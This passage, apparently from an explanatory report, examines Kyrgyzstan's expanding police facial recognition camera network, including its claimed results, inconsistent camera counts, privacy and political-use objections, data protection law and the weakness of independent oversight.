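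These figures lack a comparison. The police arrested wanted people and solved crimes before they had the cameras, and they would have caught some of the same people without them. Estimating the cameras' effect would require the total number of wanted people detained each year, with and without the help of cameras, and the trend in crime on similar streets that have none. Comparing streets requires care because, as Batyrbaev explained, specialists first look for the places where crimes are most frequent when choosing camera sites. Crime at a site chosen after an unusually bad year may fall the next year even if the camera has no effect.

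Batyrbaev also claimed that the country had no unsolved serious and high-profile crimes, such as robbery or rape. This could be true even with 4,192 suspects at large, because the police may treat a crime as solved once they have identified a suspect, and the prosecutors did not break the number down by offence. But 3,848 of these suspects had been on the run since before 2025, so a large backlog remains despite the cameras.

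Individual cases are better evidence that the system can help. In July 2026, Safe Country cameras helped police catch a man suspected of a fatal stabbing in Osh, RFE/RL's Kyrgyz Service reported, citing the ministry. Batyrbaev said the cameras had also helped find 234 people and reunite them with their families, and that operators had sent help to people with frostbite. However, the ministry chooses which cases to announce and has little reason to publicise a mistaken stop.

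### From city squares to schools and ski slopes

In early 2023 Bishkek's district administrations began installing facial recognition cameras, which the ministry planned to connect to its central system within three months. 24.kg's *Facial recognition cameras to be installed in all districts of Bishkek* put the national total at 2,177 cameras, 519 of them with facial recognition. A year later the ministry reported that just over 100 cameras were connected to the recognition system. The figures of 519 and just over 100 could both be correct if the police had not yet connected many of the capable cameras to the software.

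The network then spread to small places. In August 2024, ID Tech's *Tiny Kyrgyz Town Joins Sprawling Biometric Surveillance Network* reported that Baetov, a village of just over 10,000 people, had received cameras that read faces and number plates at the village entrance, in the central square and at government offices.

Facial recognition cameras then spread to schools. The Bishkek police said in early 2025 that they had equipped 109 schools over two years, according to 24.kg's *Facial recognition cameras installed in 109 schools in Bishkek*. Privacy International's *109 schools install facial recognition in Kyrgyzstan capital* puts the number of cameras at 218, with 144 linked to the police. The police cited children's safety, which a watchlist could serve by flagging a wanted adult at the gate. They also expected the cameras to improve pupils' behaviour, which implies watching the pupils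 themselves, since a list of wanted criminals would not help with that.

Such installations have been national policy since 2025 under the Safe Country project. The ministry began with a pilot in the Issyk-Kul region, where the cameras rotate 360 degrees, have 28x zoom and send their pictures to both the regional and the national centre, as 24.kg reported. The interior minister made local police chiefs personally responsible for the project. The ministry also connects other organisations' cameras if they meet its technical requirements, which gives it remote access to them and lets it expand its network without buying more cameras.

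In early December 2026, Kabar reported that two situation centres were watching the Ala-Too Resort, a ski resort in Issyk-Kul, around the clock. The cameras there recognise faces and read number plates, so one device now does two jobs that began in separate police and traffic systems. During large events, staff watch the crowd live and alert other services if necessary.

Around September 2025 the ministry was testing cameras that use artificial intelligence to alert operators to fires and gatherings. Detecting a crowd does not require identifying anyone in it, but if the camera also recognises faces, the police could then check who is there. The ministry has presented the alerts as a way to reduce its operators' workload and has not said how large a gathering must be to trigger one.

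### How many cameras there are

Official totals differ too much to all describe the same network. 24.kg's *About 25,000 video cameras installed in Kyrgyzstan* gives the early figure in the table, and 24.kg's *Number of surveillance cameras in Kyrgyzstan planned to be increased to 20,000* gives the regional counts. K-News reported the September 2026 statement.

| Date | Speaker | Number | What the speaker counted |
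|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Sultan Makilov, Interior Ministry press service | About 25,000 | Cameras installed under Safe Country, including in schools |
| About September 2025 | Almaz Batyrbaev, Public Security Service | Over 3,000 | Cameras installed and connected, about 1,500 with facial recognition |
| About October 2025 | Daiyrbek Orunbekov, presidential administration | 2,144 (sum of his regional figures) | "Safe City" cameras in the regions and the cities of Bishkek and Osh |
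| September 2026 | Ulan Niyazbekov, interior minister | Over 10,000 | Video cameras operating nationwide |

The police are unlikely to have removed 22,000 cameras during 2025. Makilov probably included cameras belonging to schools, companies and other organisations, while Batyrbaev counted those his service monitored. But Makilov also said all the cameras were connected to the ministry's database, although the Bishkek police were still connecting some school cameras. Orunbekov's lower total may leave out some types of camera or be older.

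The number of cameras that recognise faces matters more for privacy and false alerts than any of these totals. By the police's count, it rose from 20 in the capital in 2021 to about 1,500 nationwide in 2025. Niyazbekov gave no such figure in 2026.

On 18 November, six weeks before Niyazbekov's deadline for 20,000 cameras, cabinet head Adylbek Kasymaliev told parliament that the country had over 10,000, K-News reported. If that count was current and the true number was close to 10,000, the ministry would have had to add about 230 cameras a day to meet the target. It could do this faster by connecting cameras that schools and businesses already own.

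## Privacy objections, the law and the government's replies

Objections to the police cameras began when the Bishkek command centre opened in autumn 2019. Critics wanted to know what the government had agreed with CEIEC, who could see the pictures and how long the police would keep them.

### Secret terms and no consultation

In November 2019 Human Rights Watch objected that the government had approved facial recognition without consulting the public. It asked the government to pause the rollout, disclose the details of the CEIEC deal and provide privacy protections that meet international standards. EUCAM reported that the Civic Control Committee, a group of more than 70 Kyrgyz NGOs that monitors government projects, called for a moratorium on the technology. One of its members, Dinara Oshurakhunova, told RFE/RL's Kyrgyz Service that police officers were known to have committed crimes with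 criminals. She asked how such a force might use the data of six million people.

Publishing the contract would answer Human Rights Watch's objection but not Oshurakhunova's, because good contract terms do not stop a corrupt officer with access to the system from misusing it. Addressing her concern would require a log of every search and someone outside the police to read it.

The government did not pause the rollout or publish the agreement. According to EUCAM, the government replied that facial recognition cameras fitted its strategy of reducing traffic violations and accidents. That strategy is a reason to install traffic cameras, but the police do not need a driver's face to issue a fine. The public debate was brief. EUCAM named the committee and the Civil Initiative on Internet Policy, an NGO that works on technology law, among the few groups that reacted at first. It also noted that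 most human rights organisations lacked technical expertise.

### Foreign access to the data

Human Rights Watch also asked whether any legal safeguard kept CEIEC away from the images, and it wrote to the company but received no answer. EUCAM added that CEIEC had installed cameras for a large surveillance project in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the authorities track Uyghurs with facial recognition. That record is a good reason to ask about access, but it is not evidence that CEIEC has seen any Kyrgyz data. The company may be able to see the data if it maintains the software remotely, but not if it handed over a closed system, and the government has not explained which arrangement applied in Bishkek.

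Erica Marat, a political scientist at the National Defense University in Washington, wrote in a 2020 memo for PONARS Eurasia that Vega collected its data in a cloud operated from Russia. This is compatible with CABAR's report that the Kyrgyz security committee kept a backup data centre, since the records could have been in both places. Kyrgyztelecom now runs the traffic cameras. The change of operator should have ended Vega's routine access, but it would not have erased any copies abroad.

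Some data may also reach Russia officially. Daryo's *Kyrgyzstan ratifies exchange of citizens personal data with Kazakhstan and Russia* (2023) describes an agreement to exchange data on citizenship, migration registration, identity documents, property and criminal liability. In June 2023 Kyrgyzstan had not yet completed its procedures for the agreement. A year later ID Tech found no indication that the Kyrgyz facial recognition system was directly integrated with Russia's, although it said the Kyrgyz system was arguably a de facto extension of the Russian one. The two countries can cooperate without such a link, since Russia supplies the names and the Kyrgyz police search for the people and hand them over.

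### Leaks and paid access

The objection that camera data is handled carelessly has the firmest evidence, because it rests on events that had already happened by early 2020. According to EUCAM, a leak of data from the traffic cameras set off a public controversy over who was driving which car. EUCAM does not identify the source of the leak. Pictures taken only to issue fines could still expose where someone had been and with whom.

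In November 2019 it also emerged that the state registration agency had been selling citizens' data to banks, telephone companies and other businesses since December 2017. The agency did not deny this, and replied that releasing passport data was a state service available for a fee. Better security would not have prevented the sales, because the agency itself had authorised them.

EUCAM mentions a third case, known as Samara-gate. It says Sooronbay Jeenbekov used citizens' personal data to win the 2017 presidential election, two years before he opened the command centre. EUCAM cites no court finding that he did.

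### Political use

In the most serious allegation, RFE/RL linked three Russian opponents of the Kremlin, Aleksei Rozhkov, Alena Krylova and Lev Skoryakin, to the first four detentions under the enlarged watchlist of June 2023. The Interior Ministry did not name the four people detained, and neither it nor the security committee answered RFE/RL's questions. RFE/RL gives no direct evidence that a camera identified any of the three Russians.

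Officers arrested Krylova on 4 June as she walked through the city centre. A camera alert could have led them to her, but so could ordinary surveillance. A camera alert fits Rozhkov's case less well, and the police may well have found him by other means. According to a fellow activist who had spoken to his lawyer, five to seven operatives took him from his rented flat early in the morning. A Russian court listed him as a defendant on 5 June. If he was in Russia by then, the police had at most three days from the start of the search on 2 June to spot him, find his address and send him across the border.

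The charges differ too. Rozhkov does not deny burning down a military recruitment office. Russia accuses Krylova of helping to set up a group that it considers extremist. It wants Skoryakin over a 2021 protest outside a security service building, but a colleague says he did not take part in the protest.

The objection holds however these three were caught. Russia puts political opponents on its wanted list, and the ministry loaded that list, so the system will flag dissidents even if it recognises only wanted people, as Almaz Batyrbaev has assured the public. To prevent this, someone would have to remove political cases before the names are loaded, and the ministry has not mentioned such a check in its reported statements. Asylum law gives some protection once someone has been caught. Kyrgyzstan could not deport Krylova while it considered her application.

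Whether or not cameras played a part, the arrests affected Russians living in Kyrgyzstan. Stas Zakharkin, a Russian journalist in Bishkek, told RFE/RL that some of his compatriots were leaving. As many as 30,000 Russians had come to the country in the first year of the war in Ukraine.

Human Rights Watch had warned in 2019 that facial recognition could also discourage people from speaking out and assembling. Political surveillance has a precedent in Kyrgyzstan. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates internet freedom, reports that in August 2021 the Interior Ministry admitted tapping several people's phones, allegedly over their role in the October 2020 protests. Some of them had taken no part.

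Access Now and Freedom for Eurasia's *Joint Submission to the United Nations Human Rights Council* (2024) lists privacy among the rights that recent Kyrgyz laws have affected. It also describes a court-enforced ban on rallies in Bishkek, in place since March 2022. While such a ban lasts, the crowd alerts the ministry has tested could bring officers to a peaceful rally simply because people have gathered. It is unclear whether this has happened.

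### Cameras in schools

The 2019 objections predate the school cameras, but Privacy International has since drawn attention to the ones in Bishkek. Pupils have to pass the camera at the school gate every day, while adults can sometimes avoid a street camera by taking another route. If the police kept the data, they would have a record of when each child came and went.

In its explanatory note to the draft Digital Code, the government acknowledged that no clear rule prevented state bodies from making public services conditional on biometric data, which are measurements of the body such as a facial template. It called for guarantees against discrimination for people who refuse to provide such data. A school that identifies its pupils by face could test such a guarantee, but the police have not explained whether parents in Bishkek can refuse.

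President Sadyr Japarov defends cameras near schools as a matter of road safety. In April 2026, when a resident of the Osh region told him that three pupils had recently been hit near a school, he replied by citing the plan for up to 20,000 cameras nationwide (Kudrenok 2026, *Smart Surveillance*). A speed camera outside the school would address this real danger without recognising children's faces.

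### Checking the government's case

The arrests are the ministry's best argument. Batyrbaev gave 24.kg the example of a homeless man whom Russia had wanted for seven years on a murder charge. Police had no home address at which to wait for him, so his arrest may well have depended on a camera.

Batyrbaev's assurance about wanted persons addresses privacy more directly, but it may mean only that officers receive an alert when a wanted person passes. He did not explain how soon the software deletes everyone else's templates or whether officers can search old recordings for someone who is not wanted. EUCAM warned that such data, if kept, become a permanent record of people's habits and movements.

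An independent auditor could check the assurance with four things:

- the watchlist, with the legal ground for each entry and the officer who added it
- the deletion settings for templates that match nobody
- a log of every search of the recordings
- a trial in which volunteers who are not wanted walk past the cameras and operators then try to trace them

The trial would be the most useful because it would not rely on the ministry's own records. An auditor would also need the number of false alerts.

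### The law in 2019

When the command centre opened, the constitution protected privacy and a 2008 law protected personal data. Human Rights Watch acknowledged both, but pointed to broad exemptions for security and law enforcement and to the lack of any law on facial recognition.

Under the Kyrgyz Republic's *On personal data* (2008), consent was only one of several grounds for using someone's data. A state body could do without it when it needed the data to carry out its legal duties, and separate legislation governed data that law enforcement had obtained. People ordinarily had a right to see their own data, but the authorities could restrict access to data from covert police inquiries unless the inquiry had broken the law. A person seeking restricted data would therefore have had to show that the police acted illegally, possibly without the records needed to prove it.

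One clause of the law forbade holders of personal data to combine datasets for automated processing if they had been collected for different purposes. This could have hindered joining traffic, street and school cameras in one system. However, the law provided for a supervisory authority in 2008, and the government did not create one until September 2021, according to Freedom House.

Human Rights Watch wrote that the 2014 biometric registration law required consent, but Nationality for All, an organisation concerned with statelessness, describes registration as mandatory for every citizen. If citizens had to register, their consent meant little. The law covers facial images, so the state holds photographs that the police could in principle use to expand a watchlist of wanted persons to the whole adult population. Batyrbaev's assurance implies that the police have not done this, and the audit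 described above could confirm it.

Freedom House reports that in May 2022 parliament passed a law that would let the security service carry out video and audio surveillance without a prior court decision.

### The Digital Code

The Digital Code has since replaced the 2008 law. According to Akchabar's *The President signed the Digital Code* (2025), parliament adopted it on 18 June 2025 and it was to take effect six months after its signing was announced. The president signed it on 31 July, so the start date should be around the beginning of February 2026. Kabar's *Digital Code of Kyrgyzstan comes into force in 2026* confirms the year.

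On paper, the Digital Code protects facial data better than the 2008 law did. It lists biometric data as a special category, which the earlier law did not, and requires explicit consent for their use, according to *Data Access and Control in Young States* (Dzhusupov, 2026), a policy brief for the OSCE Academy in Bishkek. But the code also provides for the processing of citizens' facial images, fingerprints and signatures. *Personal Data* (2026), by the National Investment Agency and the consultancy Baker Tilly, explains that the code also allows personal data to be used without consent for public tasks. Dzhusupov, a lawyer, warns that such broad grounds may tilt the balance towards the state. The police would presumably rely on them, since nobody can ask every passer-by for consent.

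*Цифровой кодекс*, a set of slides on the website of the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law, sets out several other rules that bear on the cameras:

- **Artificial intelligence.** Anyone may develop and use it freely unless the system is prohibited or high-risk. Owners of high-risk systems must publish their test results, which for facial recognition could include the missing accuracy figures. But the owner decides whether its system increases the risk to people's rights, so the Interior Ministry would be classifying its own software.
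- **Automated decisions.** A person can demand that a human review a decision made without human involvement. This may add little here, because an official already signs each traffic fine and an officer checks each facial match.
- **Leaks.** Whoever holds the data must notify the regulator within 72 hours of discovering an incident. After a leak like that of the traffic-camera records, officials could no longer lawfully keep the regulator in the dark.
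- **Shared data.** State bodies should collect data once and use them many times. Dzhusupov lists purpose limitation among the code's principles, but this emphasis on reuse differs from the outright ban on combining datasets in the law of 2008.

The code protects phone calls and messages more strictly than faces. Dzhusupov explains that, apart from the service provider's technical access, anyone other than the parties needs a court order to access them, and the order must cover a particular person and a set period. Facial recognition cannot work that way because the software has to scan everybody to find one person. He adds that some law enforcement bodies argue that other laws can give them access to protected data, and press parliament to pass such laws.

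Parliament soon took up such a bill. Eurasianet's *Kyrgyzstan’s security service set to get expanded surveillance mandate* (2026) reported in May that the bill had passed its first reading. It would let state agents follow citizens' movements with facial recognition and give the security service "unimpeded access" to telephone companies' data on their users. The service's deputy head, Alisher Erbayev, argued that the law was needed to fill a "legal vacuum". If he meant that existing law did not cover facial recognition, he was conceding a point Human Rights Watch had made in 2019.

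In July, K-News reported that the president had signed a law aligning the rules for covert investigations and counter-intelligence with the Digital Code. Parliament had adopted it on 4 June. This is probably the same bill, since it also governs the special services' access to telephone companies' databases. It is uncertain whether the clause on facial recognition survived the later readings.

### Who supervises the police

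The State Agency for Personal Data Protection supervises the handling of personal data, including by public bodies. In the agency's first years, the note to the draft Digital Code described its powers as significantly limited. Maralbaeva's 2025 law article *Тенденции развития законодательства Кыргызской Республики в сфере защиты персональных данных* found that Kyrgyz data protection law only partly met international standards.

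The agency and the Interior Ministry both belong to the cabinet. The agency's former head, Nuriya Kutnaeva, became minister of digital development in September 2023, when that ministry was responsible for Safe City. This shows how close the agency is to the bodies it oversees, though not that she was lenient as a supervisor.

The agency's reported measures cover personal data in general. Every organisation that handles such data must enter a public register, and failure to do so has been an offence since the start of 2026, according to 24.kg's *Kyrgyzstan introduced fines for work with personal data without registration*. Checking the register for an entry on the police cameras would be an easy first step. In October 2026 the agency's director, Kutman Mamyrov, announced a pilot service that shows citizens who has requested their data, when and on what grounds. K-News lists the first five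 bodies connected: the tax service, the population registry, the Social Fund, the land agency and the Health Ministry. The police are not among them. There is no reported case of the agency inspecting police cameras or ordering changes to how they work.

### Kloop and outside scrutiny

Journalists and NGOs matter more because there is so little official supervision. EUCAM saw investigative journalists as powerful allies for privacy campaigners because they had already uncovered cases where the authorities misused personal data. Kloop, a Bishkek outlet known for investigating corruption, had the skills to do this work.

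Prosecutors sued to close Kloop's parent foundation in August 2023, according to Access Now and Freedom for Eurasia. They argued that the foundation had not registered as a media outlet and had worked outside its charter, and complained that its articles sharply criticised the government. The authorities blocked Kloop's websites that autumn after it refused to remove a report about the alleged torture of a jailed politician. A court ordered the foundation's liquidation in February 2024. The appeal court did not examine the merits because, it said, one copy of the appeal had not reached the Justice Ministry, although Kloop had evidence that it had.

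Kloop's journalists kept working, and in May 2025 the security service raided its offices and the homes of its staff and arrested eight current and former employees, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Kyrgyz authorities raid homes, offices of Kloop news staff, arrest 8* (2025). Kloop's founder, Rinat Tuhvatshin, said that officers had questioned them without lawyers. The security service accused the outlet of working illegally after its liquidation and of trying to provoke unrest. The court that sent the two camera operators to prison that September also convicted two accountants and sentenced them to three years of restricted freedom, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; Kyrgyzstan* (2026).

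The case makes Safe City harder to investigate, although the reported charges had nothing to do with the cameras or facial recognition, so it is not evidence that the authorities wanted to protect the system from scrutiny. An investigation would need leaked contracts, sources inside the ministry and people willing to describe a wrongful stop. Anyone who could help now has more reason to keep quiet. Accountants were among those convicted, so people who do no reporting are also at risk.

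NGOs also face new pressure. According to EUCAM, Kyrgyz civil society helped defeat a Russian-style bill on "foreign agents" in 2014, but Japarov signed a similar law in April 2024. It requires foreign-funded groups that engage in loosely defined "political activities" to register as foreign representatives. If they don't register, officials can suspend them for up to six months without a court decision. A campaign for a moratorium on facial recognition could easily count as political.

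Even cautious journalists now risk a fine when they report on the cameras. According to Human Rights Watch, since 2025 the Ministry of Culture has been able to impose fines of up to 200,000 soms, without a judge's approval, for false information that harms a person's reputation. A journalist who reports that an officer wrongly detained someone after a facial match may need the alert and the two matched pictures to prove it, but the police hold that evidence.
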